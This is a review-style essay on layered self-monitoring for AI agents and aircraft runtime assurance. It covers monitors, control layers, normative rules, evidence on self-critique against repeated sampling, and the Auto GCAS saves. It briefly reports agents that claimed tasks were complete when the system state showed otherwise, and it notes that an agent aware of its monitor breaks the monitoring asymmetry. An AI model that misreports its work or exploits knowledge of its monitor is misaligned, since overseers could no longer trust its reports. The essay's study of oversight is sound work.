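# Layered self-monitoring in AI systems and the evidence that it improves reliability

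## The four layers and the claim made for them

In an AI system with layered self-monitoring, one part does the task while other parts check its work, step in when it goes wrong and hold the standards for judging it. The idea is older than agents built on language models. Engineers have long put simple protective devices around complicated controllers, and a monitoring loop was central to autonomic computing, the research programme for software that manages itself.

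Language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) have revived interest in layered self-monitoring because their output is fluent, often right and hard to predict. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe the usual agent as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow. They write that a layer that monitors and regulates the whole run is "usually missing" from current frameworks.

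Much of this literature uses the term metacognition, which in psychology means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, insist that for machines the word should mean a functional equivalent, with no claim about awareness. Actual usage is looser. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed the field and found no consensus on the term, which often refers only to a model rereading and revising its own answer.

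### One invoice, four layers

For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices might receive one for £4,200 from a regular supplier, with a new bank account number. The base layer, a language model with access to the payment software, reads the invoice, finds the matching purchase order and prepares a transfer to the new account. It has done its assigned task correctly, but a changed account number is a classic sign of fraud.

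The monitoring layer compares the prepared transfer with other information, such as the account on file, the amount on the order and the list of invoices already settled. It estimates whether something is wrong but changes nothing. The control layer acts on that estimate. It can release the payment, send the invoice back for another attempt, or block the transfer and use a fallback, in this case a clerk who phones the supplier on the number in the old records.

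All of this depends on standards, which sit in the normative layer: never pay an unconfirmed account, never pay the same invoice twice, get two signatures for payments above £10,000. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version for agents in general. Global rules bind every agent, workflow rules bind every agent in one process, agent-specific rules bind one role, and situational rules apply only in certain circumstances. When rules conflict, the more general one takes precedence. An instruction to clear the backlog before the end of the quarter would be situational, so it could not override a global ban on paying unconfirmed accounts.

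The monitor also has to check the result after the payment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Shapira and colleagues on agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. A clerk would check the bank ledger out of habit, but somebody has to build that check into an agent's system.

The number four is a convention. For example, the *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (2023) had six layers, with values and moral reasoning at the top and execution at the bottom. The layers are not always separate programs, and a base layer may run checks of its own. *Epi-Logic* (2026) allows for this and still adds a monitor outside the agent, with access to signals the agent lacks. The number of layers matters much less than whether the monitor has something the base layer lacks.

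### Nelson and Narens's two levels

Most of the psychological vocabulary comes from one model of human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990) proposed it in *Metamemory* to explain how a student preparing for an exam decides what to study and when to stop. They split cognition into an object-level, which does the learning and remembering, and a meta-level, which contains a working model of the object-level. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level and updates that model. In control, information flows the other way and starts, continues or ends some object-level activity. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

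The definitions have consequences. Speaking into a handset gives the speaker no news, so control needs a separate monitoring component to work from. Monitoring can also exist with no control at all, a case that Nelson and Narens compare to a spy, or to a time traveller forbidden to affect history. And the relation is lopsided: the meta-level has a model of the object-level, but the object-level has none of the meta-level. (An AI agent that has read a description of its own monitor breaks this last condition, which the psychologists had no reason to worry about.)

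The student aims for the "norm of study", the degree of mastery they think the test will demand, plus a margin for forgetting. They keep estimating how well they have learned the material and stop when the estimate reaches the norm. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens report, college students told to study each item until they were sure of recalling it later recalled only 49% of the items. Either their estimates were far too high or they gave up early; Nelson and Narens leave the role of motivation open. They also found that people's different judgements about their own memory (how hard an item will be to learn, how well they have learned it, whether they will recognise it later) correlate only weakly with one another, so accuracy in one may not carry over to the others. They nevertheless defend self-monitoring, because a system can use even a distorted report about itself to change its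 behaviour.

*Knowing When to Critique* (2025) implements the layered model almost literally, using language-model agents. Its monitoring agent receives the answering agent's complete output, which it can read but not change. It may question whether an answer exists, is complete and is appropriate, but is instructed not to supply one. The paper uses two agents on the grounds that a single model that writes and assesses an answer in the same call tends to favour its own work.

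The four-layer scheme treats monitoring and control as separate components, whereas Nelson and Narens treated them as two directions of information flow between two levels. More importantly, it lets someone other than the learner set the standard. In Nelson and Narens's model, the student sets the norm of study, and an invoice agent built the same way would decide for itself how sure it had to be before paying. With a normative layer, the company decides and records the decision where the agent cannot quietly relax it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) takes this approach for robots and traces it to earlier work on distributed systems, in which engineers moved policy out of the control code and into explicit statements. An auditor can read such a statement, and a finance director can change the £10,000 limit without retraining anything. A normative layer can also define what counts as an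 error, with a rule such as "never pay the same invoice twice", whereas a norm of study is only a quantity.

### The claim and its four premises

Ji and colleagues hold that monitoring, evaluation, control and adaptation, when properly combined, make a system's work more reliable, useful and accountable. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark of self-monitoring, is based on a narrower claim, that reliability depends on both giving right answers and identifying which answers are wrong. On this view, a model that gives fewer right answers but flags its errors accurately is often more useful. *Gubernaut* (2026) adds that a separate regulating layer can log what it sensed and did, so an outsider can inspect the regulation directly instead of inferring it from the system's behaviour. The idea has also spread beyond the research literature. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model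 misalignment*, published in October 2026, describes a layered monitoring system for the company's agents.

Why should adding a layer reduce errors, though, when the layer is itself a fallible piece of software? The argument needs four premises.

Checking has to be easier than doing, and there is decent evidence that for language models it often is. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three gaps between producing and verifying. The first is computational: anyone can check a finished timetable against its constraints, but finding one that meets them may take enormous effort. The second is aesthetic, as when a reader recognises great prose but cannot write it. The third is factual, and they measured it by training eight open models on invented facts. The models recognised correct statements before they could produce them, and retained recognition better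 than production when training moved to other material.

Results in mathematics are similar. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models marked their own solutions to hard open-ended problems step by step. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the difference, which was negative on a few problems, is what the checking contributed.

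This premise has limits. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new one, their models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A monitor that relied on a model's memory of a supplier's bank details could therefore approve the closed account as well as the current one, while a lookup in an up-to-date file would not. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that success at checking depends on the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model that produced the answer, as well as on the checker. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which a good verifier is sound, uses few resources, and stays sound after a system has trained against it. It argues that such verifiers exist today only where formal rules settle the matter, as in mathematical proof, running code and games. Formal rules settle the tax on an invoice, which an exact checker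 (a test that decides by computation whether an output meets a stated requirement) can recompute, but they don't settle whether a consultant's fee is reasonable.

The monitor must also fail on different cases from the base layer. If it misses the same errors that the agent misses, the second layer adds cost and reassurance but little else. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports an extreme case from a test of Reflexion, a method in which a language model assesses its own answer and tries again if the assessment is bad. The smallest model in the study approved its answer to every question on two benchmarks, so the retry never ran. From outside, such a monitor looks the same as one with nothing to report. People have a comparable weakness. When they reason in a hurry, the ease with which an answer comes creates an illusion that it is correct, according to the Open Encyclopedia of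 Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*.

The control layer must also have a better action available when an alarm goes off. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, there is less evidence that language models regulate their behaviour than that they carry usable signals about it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found that models' reports of confidence tracked their accuracy but had little effect on how they went on to reason. Its remedy, a control layer around an unchanged Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised scores in science, coding and multimodal reasoning. But the action has to suit the alarm. The invoice agent is well placed because holding a payment for a day does little harm and a clerk can phone to check it. If the only option is to ask the same model to try again, it is far from clear that the second answer will be better, and Ji and colleagues warn that poor critique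 can steer a system away from a good answer.

Last, the standards must stay fixed while the system judges everything else by them. Suppose software flags any invoice well above the supplier's usual amount, but recalculates "usual" every month from past payments. A supplier who raises the bill by 3% a month will never trigger a flag, because the usual amount rises too. This is a small case of value drift, the gradual change in the standards that guide a system. The premise ensures only that the monitor applies the same standards over time, and those standards may still be bad.

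Any of these premises can fail while the other three hold, and nothing in the architecture guarantees them.

### A thousand tasks

A numerical example shows how much the claim depends on the third premise. Suppose the base layer attempts 1,000 tasks and gets 100 wrong. The monitor's catch rate is the share of those 100 errors that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of the 900 correct actions that it flags. Each flagged task goes to the fallback, whose answer replaces the original.

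If the monitor has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and the fallback is right 90% of the time, the monitor misses 20 errors and catches 80. The fallback gets 8 of those 80 wrong. The monitor also raises 45 false alarms, and the fallback replaces an average of 4.5 of those correct answers with wrong ones. The total is 32.5 errors, about a third of the original 100.

In a worse case with the same catch rate, the fallback repairs only 20% of the caught errors, the false alarm rate is 10%, and the fallback is right on 80% of the false alarms.

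| | Good fallback | Poor fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the monitor misses | 20 | 20 |
| Caught errors the fallback fails to repair | 8 | 64 |
| Correct answers spoiled after a false alarm | 4.5 | 18 |
| Errors remaining | 32.5 | 102 |

With 102 errors, the system does worse than it did with no monitor, even though the monitor catches as many errors as before. A fallback this poor is plausible because errors concentrate in hard cases, and a fallback that does well on average may do badly on the tasks the base layer gets wrong.

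In general, let E be the number of base errors and K the number of correct actions, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, r the share of caught errors that the fallback repairs, and s the share of false alarms on which it still gives a right answer. Then

errors remaining = E(1 − cr) + Kf(1 − s),

and the extra layer reduces errors only if Ecr is greater than Kf(1 − s). One consequence is easy to overlook. As the base layer improves, E shrinks and K grows, so the repairs become fewer and the spoiled answers more numerous. The good set-up in the table starts to do harm once the base layer makes fewer than about seven errors in a thousand. A monitor that earned its place beside last year's model may not earn it beside this year's.

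The sum counts all errors equally, but in accounting some do more harm than others. Wrongly holding a good invoice only delays a payment, whereas money sent to a thief is lost. A company might sensibly accept 102 errors that cause delays to avoid 100 that lose money. It would also have to count the interruptions from flagged tasks, 125 in the good case and 170 in the poor one, where more than half the flags are false.

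### Kinds of evidence, and a fair comparison

A proof, an experiment or a record of use can support a layered design. A proof shows that certain failures cannot happen if certain assumptions hold. For example, it might show that the payment software never releases more than £10,000 without two signatures, provided that every payment goes through it. Within its assumptions, a proof covers cases that nobody has tried, but it doesn't show whether payments can reach the bank by another route.

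A controlled experiment runs the same tasks with and without the layer. If nothing else differs, the layer accounts for the difference in errors, at least on those tasks. A field record follows a system in ordinary use, with real invoices and unusual cases. In their proposals for measuring agents, Upreti and colleagues say that observation in deployment catches slow drift and rare failures that staged tests miss, but leaves the cause unresolved. If a year's record shows few bad payments, the monitor might have prevented them, the invoices might have been easy, or some bad payments might still be undetected.

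Experiments can also mislead if they make the wrong comparison. An extra layer nearly always adds resources, such as parameters, computing time or attempts. Mirzaei's example is Self-Refine, in which a language model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls to the model. If the final answer is better than the first, the improvement may come from the criticism or just from the extra calls. To tell which, researchers can use a matched baseline, a comparison system with the same resources but without the layer. For language models, a natural matched baseline is to ask the question several times and keep the most frequent answer.

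Mirzaei compared seven methods with repeated sampling on open models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The comparison counted every token (the word fragments a model generates) used for criticism and checking. No method reliably beat repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, and repeated sampling did better in all 18 comparisons in which a model inspected its own output. Most of the individual differences could be noise, since only two remained significant after correction for the study's 36 comparisons, but the consistent direction of those 18 results is hard to dismiss. The sample is also narrow, covering only small models doing mathematics.

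Groups of models that criticise each other's answers fare much the same. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate among copies of a model beat a single copy by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks, averaged over 23 models. Against nine independent samples and a vote, at the same budget, the advantage vanished on two of the three and turned into a loss of 2.3 points on the other. *PACE* (2026) pooled nine studies of multi-agent systems and found average gains of zero or below wherever the studies equalised budgets or compared against repeated sampling. (Most of the studies with looser comparisons averaged no gain either, so unequal budgets cannot be the whole story.)

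Some evidence points the other way. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), self-correction was the strongest method overall, and generally equalled or beat a single agent with ten times the usual output allowance. But the single-agent baseline was only loosely matched, because the models stopped well short of the allowance and worked from a differently worded prompt.

A fair test has to match more than computing time. A monitor like the one in *Epi-Logic* has access to signals that the agent lacks, so an improvement credited to the architecture may come from the extra information. If the invoice monitor can consult the supplier file and the agent cannot, a fair test gives the agent the file too and counts the errors again.

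## Three recent blueprints and what has been tested

Several recent papers describe layered designs in detail, with equations for the monitor and rules for the controller. Three of them differ mainly in where the monitor gets its information. In *Epi-Logic* (September 2026), the monitor draws partly on sources outside the agent. In *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025), auditors track the results of many decisions over time. In *Do LLMs Dream of Electric Emotions?* (Sethi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), language models assess themselves, and the resulting scores determine when a question gets longer thought.

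None of these designs has quite the four layers of the invoice example.

| | *Epi-Logic* | Basir | Sethi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base layer | Operational agent | The AI system and its users, outside the six layers | A group of language models answering quickly |
| Monitoring layer | Epistemic monitor, calibration layer | User feedback, continuous auditing | Merged with the base layer |
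| Control layer | Intervention logic, schema library | Built-in safeguards, corrective action, governance board | Thresholds and assigned roles |
| Normative layer | Merged into the schema | Value constraints, governance board | Missing |

### A monitor that checks the frame

An agent can calculate correctly and still fail because it misunderstands the situation. Suppose a company negotiates lower prices in a new contract, but the supplier keeps billing the old ones. An invoice agent that still works from the old contract finds that every bill matches the price list, and pays it. *Epi-Logic* calls this schema mismatch. It differs from hallucination, in which a model typically states something false or unsupported, because each fact may be correct within a frame that no longer applies.

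A schema S = (V, E, G, A, M) is a written description of that frame in five parts. V is the set of variables the agent observes, such as suppliers, amounts and dates. E is a model of what to expect of them, such as a monthly bill within 10% of the last one. G is a set of validity conditions that a program can check, such as whether the contract is still in force. A is a set of hard limits on action, such as the ban on paying an unconfirmed account. M holds records about the schema itself, including its version, validation status and alternatives.

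The normative layer has therefore merged with the agent's picture of the world, whereas designers of ethical robots often separate reasoning about what is allowed from reasoning about how to reach a goal. The system does separate the two when it responds to a breach. If A is breached, the system blocks the action or refers it to a person, but the breach has no bearing on whether the schema fits. If G is breached, the schema no longer applies, so the system looks for a replacement in a library of validated schemas and tests it in isolation. If no candidate passes, the system reduces the agent's autonomy and calls in a human reviewer.

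For mismatches that break no written condition, the monitor computes a score from seven graded signs. One is the distance between a request and the schema's usual subject matter, and another is how much the agent's answers vary when it gets the same question several times. The calibration layer supplies reference data for scaling each sign, so that d₁ to d₇ are high when something looks wrong. The monitor then takes a weighted average:

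score(t) = w₁d₁(t) + w₂d₂(t) + … + w₇d₇(t).

A score above a threshold starts the search for another schema. To catch slower changes, the monitor also keeps a running sum,

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + score(t) − μ − k),

where μ is the normal level of the score and k a small allowance. If μ is 0.30 and k is 0.05, a score that settles at 0.40 adds 0.05 at each step, and the sum reaches 0.5 after ten steps although no single score looked alarming. The design forbids a μ that follows recent scores, because a moving baseline would absorb the change it should reveal. (The supplier who raised the bill by 3% a month exploited that weakness.) A "drift budget" protects the schema in a similar way, by adding up small adjustments to E and requiring a fresh validation when they reach a limit.

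One of the two arguments for separating the monitor from the agent is that a program can check a finite list of written conditions immediately, in time proportional to the list's length, while finding out whether the agent's answer was right may take months. This is true, but passing the checks doesn't show that the answer is right. A list that omits the contract's expiry date is just as quick to check and misses the error every time. *Epi-Logic* acknowledges that only testing can show whether the conditions cover the failures that matter.

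The other property is extra information. The monitor can consult outside records of which documents are current, data about the knowledge base, statistics from repeated sampling and figures from comparable systems. At least one relevant source must reach the monitor without coming from or through the agent. An ideal detector can't do worse with more information, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The paper also cites a theorem by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that further checking stages can't raise the maximum achievable decision quality if they only reprocess the same information, but a new outside signal can. This is a good argument for adding the signal, but a weaker one for a separate monitor, since the agent could read the same records.

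*Epi-Logic* also uses results from the statistics of detecting sudden changes, which give bounds on how long an alarm takes for a given rate of false alarms. These results apply only under strong assumptions, including that successive readings are independent while conditions stay the same. An agent whose every step builds on the last seems unlikely to meet that assumption.

Outdated information can trigger an alarm whatever the score. In the paper's example, a clinical assistant is asked whether a drug suits a patient with heart failure and depression. It consults an old guideline that may lack the relevant contraindication. The answer would have been fluent and consistent, so the seven signs look normal, but the monitor finds a newer guideline with a different recommendation. The assistant then answers with lower confidence and notes that its information may be out of date.

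This seems too mild. Under the paper's own escalation rule, the schema is invalid if the outdated item is relevant to the action, and a missing contraindication surely is. The system should therefore look for another schema or a human reviewer instead of giving a hedged answer about a possibly dangerous drug.

### Governance as a controller

Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo, complains that principles such as fairness rarely become limits that a system can enforce. The remedy is to write each one as a constraint,

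cᵢ(f(x)) ≤ εᵢ,

where f(x) is the system's output for input x, cᵢ measures something that people care about and εᵢ is the most they will accept. For a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency, one such constraint limits the difference in false-negative rates between any two demographic groups. If the system overlooks 6% of urgent cases in one group and 11% in another, the difference is five percentage points, and a limit of three would count as breached.

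The Social Responsibility Stack has six layers, which turn values into constraints, model the likely social effects, build in safeguards, monitor how people use the system, audit its results after launch and govern the whole. The AI system sits outside these layers, in what control engineers call the "plant", the thing being controlled, along with the clinicians and the hospital's procedures. The plant is an unusually broad base for the six layers, which is sensible if the danger is that tired doctors accept every recommendation.

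Four signals define the system's safety envelope, the region in which it may operate:

fairness drift ≤ τ₁, autonomy ≥ τ₂, cognitive burden ≤ τ₃, explanation clarity ≥ τ₄.

Fairness drift is the distance between the system's current predictions for a group and its original ones. Autonomy, as auditors measure it, is the share of decisions that receive meaningful human review. Cognitive burden combines time lost to switching tasks and reading explanations with scores from a standard workload questionnaire, and clarity is an average comprehension score. Basir suggests illustrative limits of 0.05 for drift, 0.80 for autonomy, the existing baseline for burden and 4 out of 5 for clarity. If a hospital made 1,000 triage decisions in a week and 250 of them received no meaningful review, autonomy would be 0.75, below the 0.80 limit, and the system would be outside its envelope.

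In the paper's triage example, drift rises above its limit and autonomy falls below its minimum. The governance board authorises a partial return to an earlier version of the model, tightens the uncertainty threshold for automatic recommendations and orders retraining with more data from the affected group. Basir treats governance as supervisory control, meaning that the board sets the limits and approves the available interventions rather than sorting patients itself. Other safeguards, such as withholding an uncertain recommendation, act immediately.

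Basir explicitly does not guarantee that the system will stay within its safety envelope, whereas in some branches of control engineering such an envelope comes with a proof that it will. The formal trigger for corrective action is that a signal has already crossed its limit. Drift compares the system with its own past, so a system that is unfair on its first day and stays equally unfair has no drift. A separate constraint on false-negative rates, which is not among the four signals that define the envelope, has to catch that case.

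A further difficulty is that the board can revise the limits. This lets it correct a bad standard, but it also removes any assurance that the standards will stay fixed. A board that relaxed a limit after every breach would be much like the software that recalculates a "usual" invoice each month, although the minutes of its meetings would record the changes.

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) extends the control-engineering approach to an Alignment Control Stack of ten layers, from computer hardware to society. The paper reports no experiments. In a toy example, Perrier derives an optimal controller across two of the layers, assuming that a model's safety score is a linear function of its weights plus random noise, which is far from true of a large neural network.

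### Five scores and a switch

Sethi and colleagues address a narrower problem, which is how much effort a question deserves. Each language model in their group has a metacognitive state vector,

M = (ER, CE, EM, CI, PI),

whose entries run from 0 to 100. ER, emotional response, averages the intensities of several emotions. CE, correctness evaluation, expresses confidence in the response. EM, experiential matching, measures how closely it resembles stored knowledge and past responses. CI, conflicting information, measures contradictions within the response, between sources and over time. PI, problem importance, combines the possible consequences, urgency and scope of the problem.

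Each entry is a weighted sum of simpler scores. For correctness,

CE = α₁F₁ + α₂F₂ + α₃F₃,

where F₁ is logical consistency, F₂ factual accuracy, F₃ fit with the context, and the weights add up to one. With equal weights, scores of 90, 60 and 75 give a CE of 75. How a model is supposed to know its own factual accuracy is the hard part, and the formula leaves that to whoever supplies F₂.

The vector controls whether the system answers in a fast or a slow mode, which the paper calls System 1 and System 2 after the psychologists' terms for intuition and deliberation. In the fast mode, one or more models answer in parallel. In the slow mode, they work in sequence, for example as domain expert, critic, evaluator and synthesiser. High conflict or high importance favours the slow mode. High uncertainty, defined as 1 − CE with the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, should favour it too. In the 2025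 paper, *low* uncertainty triggers the slow mode, presumably by mistake, since that would send the most confident answers for review.

A more serious problem appears in the paper's worked example, where the vector also determines how strongly one model influences the next. With the suggested weights, the influence is

σ(0.1 ER + 0.2 CE + 0.1 EM + 0.3 PI + 0.3 CI), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/10)).

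In *Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation*, Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu (2026) give an example with an expert model, which has a correctness score of 90 and a conflict score of 20, and a critic model, which has scores of 30 and 80. They expect a confident model with little conflict to have the "louder voice", but the weighted sums are 54.5 for the expert and 54 for the critic, and both influences round to 0.996. The sums are so close because the formula adds conflict to correctness as if high conflict were also a good sign. The weights are only suggestions, and a negative weight on conflict would help, but the example gives little reason to think that the vector distinguishes a sound answer from a muddled one.

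### What exists and what would test it

The vector is the only one of the three designs that has become working software. Courchaine and colleagues wrote about 1,500 lines of Python around Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, and ran the system on a laptop. Each copy of the model scores the query, then the program assigns roles and compares the combined scores with thresholds the user can set. The models answer only after these steps, so the correctness score is in effect a forecast.

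The demonstration consists of three questions. "What is the capital of California?" stayed in the fast mode, while questions about how the fast Fourier transform works and whether people use only 10% of their brains went to the slow mode. This shows that the switch operates, but Courchaine and colleagues did not measure whether the slow answers were better or whether the switch routes questions correctly on a larger set.

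The scores are also self-reported. The website for the team's project, METIS, presents the framework as a response to language models' difficulty in assessing their own uncertainty, but the working version gets its scores by asking the models to assess themselves. The scores could still be useful, since models' reported confidence sometimes tracks their accuracy. Courchaine and colleagues leave the validation of each of the five scores to future work, so their accuracy is not yet known.

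A test would take few resources. Researchers could run a few thousand questions with known answers in both modes to see which answers the slow mode improves. If the vector sends 40% of questions to the slow mode, those questions should improve more than a random 40%, and more than the 40% chosen by the correctness score alone. The whole system should also beat repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, a baseline that self-inspection has often failed to match.

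Nobody has implemented *Epi-Logic*, but the paper sets out eight testable propositions and names a baseline for each. The central one is that a separate monitor with outside signals detects mismatches sooner than an agent that criticises its own work, and catches more of them at the same false alarm rate. The proposed test gives each rival method the same amount of computing and includes a version of the monitor without the outside signals. A suitable setting would be a knowledge base that mixes current and outdated documents, with a hidden record of which ones are outdated.

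The plan lacks a comparison with an agent that receives the outside signals directly and has no separate monitor. Some evidence suggests that outside records alone help considerably. *Epi-Logic* cites tests by Yadav on six benchmarks, in which systems that look up information before answering returned outdated values in 15 to 40% of cases when they had to give an answer. A deterministic layer that tracked which new values had replaced which old ones brought the rate close to zero without schemas or scores.

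Of the three blueprints, the Social Responsibility Stack is the furthest from being tested. Its three case studies describe how the layers would operate but contain no data, and the system status column in its illustrative scorecard is blank. Basir leaves reference implementations to future work.

The central claim is that continuous auditing with the power to intervene keeps a system within acceptable limits. A hospital group could test this by installing the same triage model and built-in safeguards in all its emergency departments. Half of the departments, chosen at random, would also get the live audits and interventions, while the rest would spend the same staff hours on ordinary periodic reviews. The trial would compare how many urgent cases are overlooked in each patient group and how long it takes to correct a disparity. The four signals would be poor outcome measures because the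 interventions target them directly, and a department can raise its autonomy score by having clinicians tick a box marked "reviewed". Replaying old patient records with an artificial disparity would be a safer way to start.

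## Aircraft and learned controllers that a safety monitor can overrule

Control engineers have for years flown a layered design that is simpler than any of those blueprints. In runtime assurance, an unverified primary controller proposes an action, and a monitor predicts where it would take the vehicle. If the result is unsafe, a verified backup replaces or modifies the action. The primary controller is the base layer, and may be a neural network, a large body of conventional software or a human pilot. The normative layer is short, often a few inequalities such as a minimum height above the ground.

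A safety monitor is attractive because engineers don't have to prove anything about the primary controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites the standard for commercial aircraft, which treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could hardly show that, since 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. The monitor and the backup controller are easier to verify because they only have to enforce the safety limits, and the verification still holds after engineers retrain the primary controller.

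### Allowed states and safe states

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m.

At 30 m from the wall, the car has touched nothing, so it is still in the allowed set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. But it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even if the driver brakes at once. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states in which the distance to the wall, d, is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2a).

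A set is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts inside it never leaves. A safe set is a forward invariant set that lies wholly within the allowed set. For the car under full braking, the margin m = d − v²/(2a) is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and so does the stopping distance, because v falls at rate a. The margin therefore stays constant, so a car that starts in the set m ≥ 0 remains in it. For example, a car that starts braking with 5 m to spare stops 5 m from the wall.

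Whether a set is invariant depends on both the car and its controller. If the driver never brakes, every state in which the car is moving towards the wall is unsafe. Engineers therefore also ask whether any controller within the vehicle's physical limits could keep it inside a set. The largest set of allowed states for which such a controller exists is called the viability kernel. For the car, this is the safe set just given.

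The monitor uses this set to test each proposal before it takes effect. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the driver wants to hold 20 m/s. From 43 m, the car would be at 41 m by the next check and could still stop, so the monitor lets the driver continue. From 41 m, the car would be at 39 m by the next check, too close to stop, so the monitor applies the brakes now, with a metre to spare.

### The backup-set theorem

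A formula describes the car's safe set, but even a simplified model of a fighter aircraft has eight state variables, which usually makes the largest safe set impractical to compute. Engineers can instead start from a small set that they know is safe and enlarge it by simulation. For a car, the small set might be "standing still, short of the wall". An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its small set might be a circle that it can fly indefinitely.

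Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, state the theorem behind this method. Let h(x) ≥ 0 define the allowed set and h_b(x) ≥ 0 the backup set. Let φ(t, x) be the state that the vehicle reaches from x after t seconds under the backup controller. For a chosen horizon T, the safe set S contains every state x that passes two tests:

h(φ(t, x)) ≥ 0 for all t from 0 to T, and h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0.

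S is the set of states from which the backup manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends in the backup set. By the theorem, S is forward invariant under the backup controller, meaning that a system that starts in S stays in S. A simulation of a few seconds is therefore enough to guarantee that the backup controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

This is because, after the vehicle starts in S and follows the backup controller for one second, the simulation from its new state covers the rest of the old path plus one new second at the end. The monitor has already found the old part to be within the limits. The new part begins in the backup set, which lies inside the allowed set and which the vehicle never leaves under the backup controller. The new state therefore passes both tests, and the same argument works for any length of time.

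The car's backup controller applies full braking, so the horizon T must be at least 4 seconds, the time the car takes to stop from 20 m/s. With a horizon of 3 seconds, the simulated car would still be moving at 5 m/s, and the monitor would reject the state even with a kilometre of clear road ahead. A horizon that is too short causes unnecessary interventions but doesn't make the monitor unsafe.

The theorem assumes that the backup set lies inside the allowed set and is forward invariant under the backup controller, and that this controller never commands more than the brakes or control surfaces can deliver. It also assumes that the equations of motion, the backup controller, h and h_b are all locally Lipschitz, which roughly means that they have no jumps or infinitely steep slopes.

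The theorem applies to a real vehicle only if the vehicle starts inside S and its sensors report its true state. The model must also predict the motion correctly, including between the instants that the simulation samples. The monitor must test where the primary controller's action leads before allowing it, and must finish the calculation in time. The machinery must then do what the backup commands.

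The method used to plan the backup manoeuvre need not be trustworthy. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a neural network can propose escape routes, provided that the monitor simulates each one and stores the last one that passed. If the network then produces nonsense, the vehicle follows the stored route.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on US Air Force F-16s in the autumn of 2014. Its base layer is a human pilot. Hobbs and Li (2023) point out in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the system contains no machine learning. Its one backup manoeuvre on the F-16 is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path of that manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path reaches a safety buffer above the terrain, the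 system flies the manoeuvre, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted "two recover" over the radio. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, the instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, did not know at first whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft, but the cockpit recording settled the question. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so the student contributed to the later part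 of the recovery.

This is a good case for a separate monitor because the two layers could fail independently. The force that drained the blood from the student's brain had no effect on the software.

The designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots are hardly ever about to hit the ground, so the system has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to prevent a crash. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

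To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers used the pilots' ratings to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the moment at which the manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. They did not count an activation within those 1.5 seconds as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

The designers also accepted that the first two requirements would lower the catch rate, because the system would miss collisions in some conditions. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can also interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off.

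Shapiro reports that before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. If those trials were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would very probably be below 0.2%. But they were planned tests, which may not represent emergencies such as a student pilot losing consciousness.

### Counting the saves

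Official accounts differ on the number of saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a short undated page, gives the lowest number among the later accounts.

| Account | Date of the count | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | May 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Undated; mentions 2019 as past | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | Undated; mentions June 2019 as future | 12 | 13 |
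| Hobbs and Li | November 2023 | 12 | 13 |

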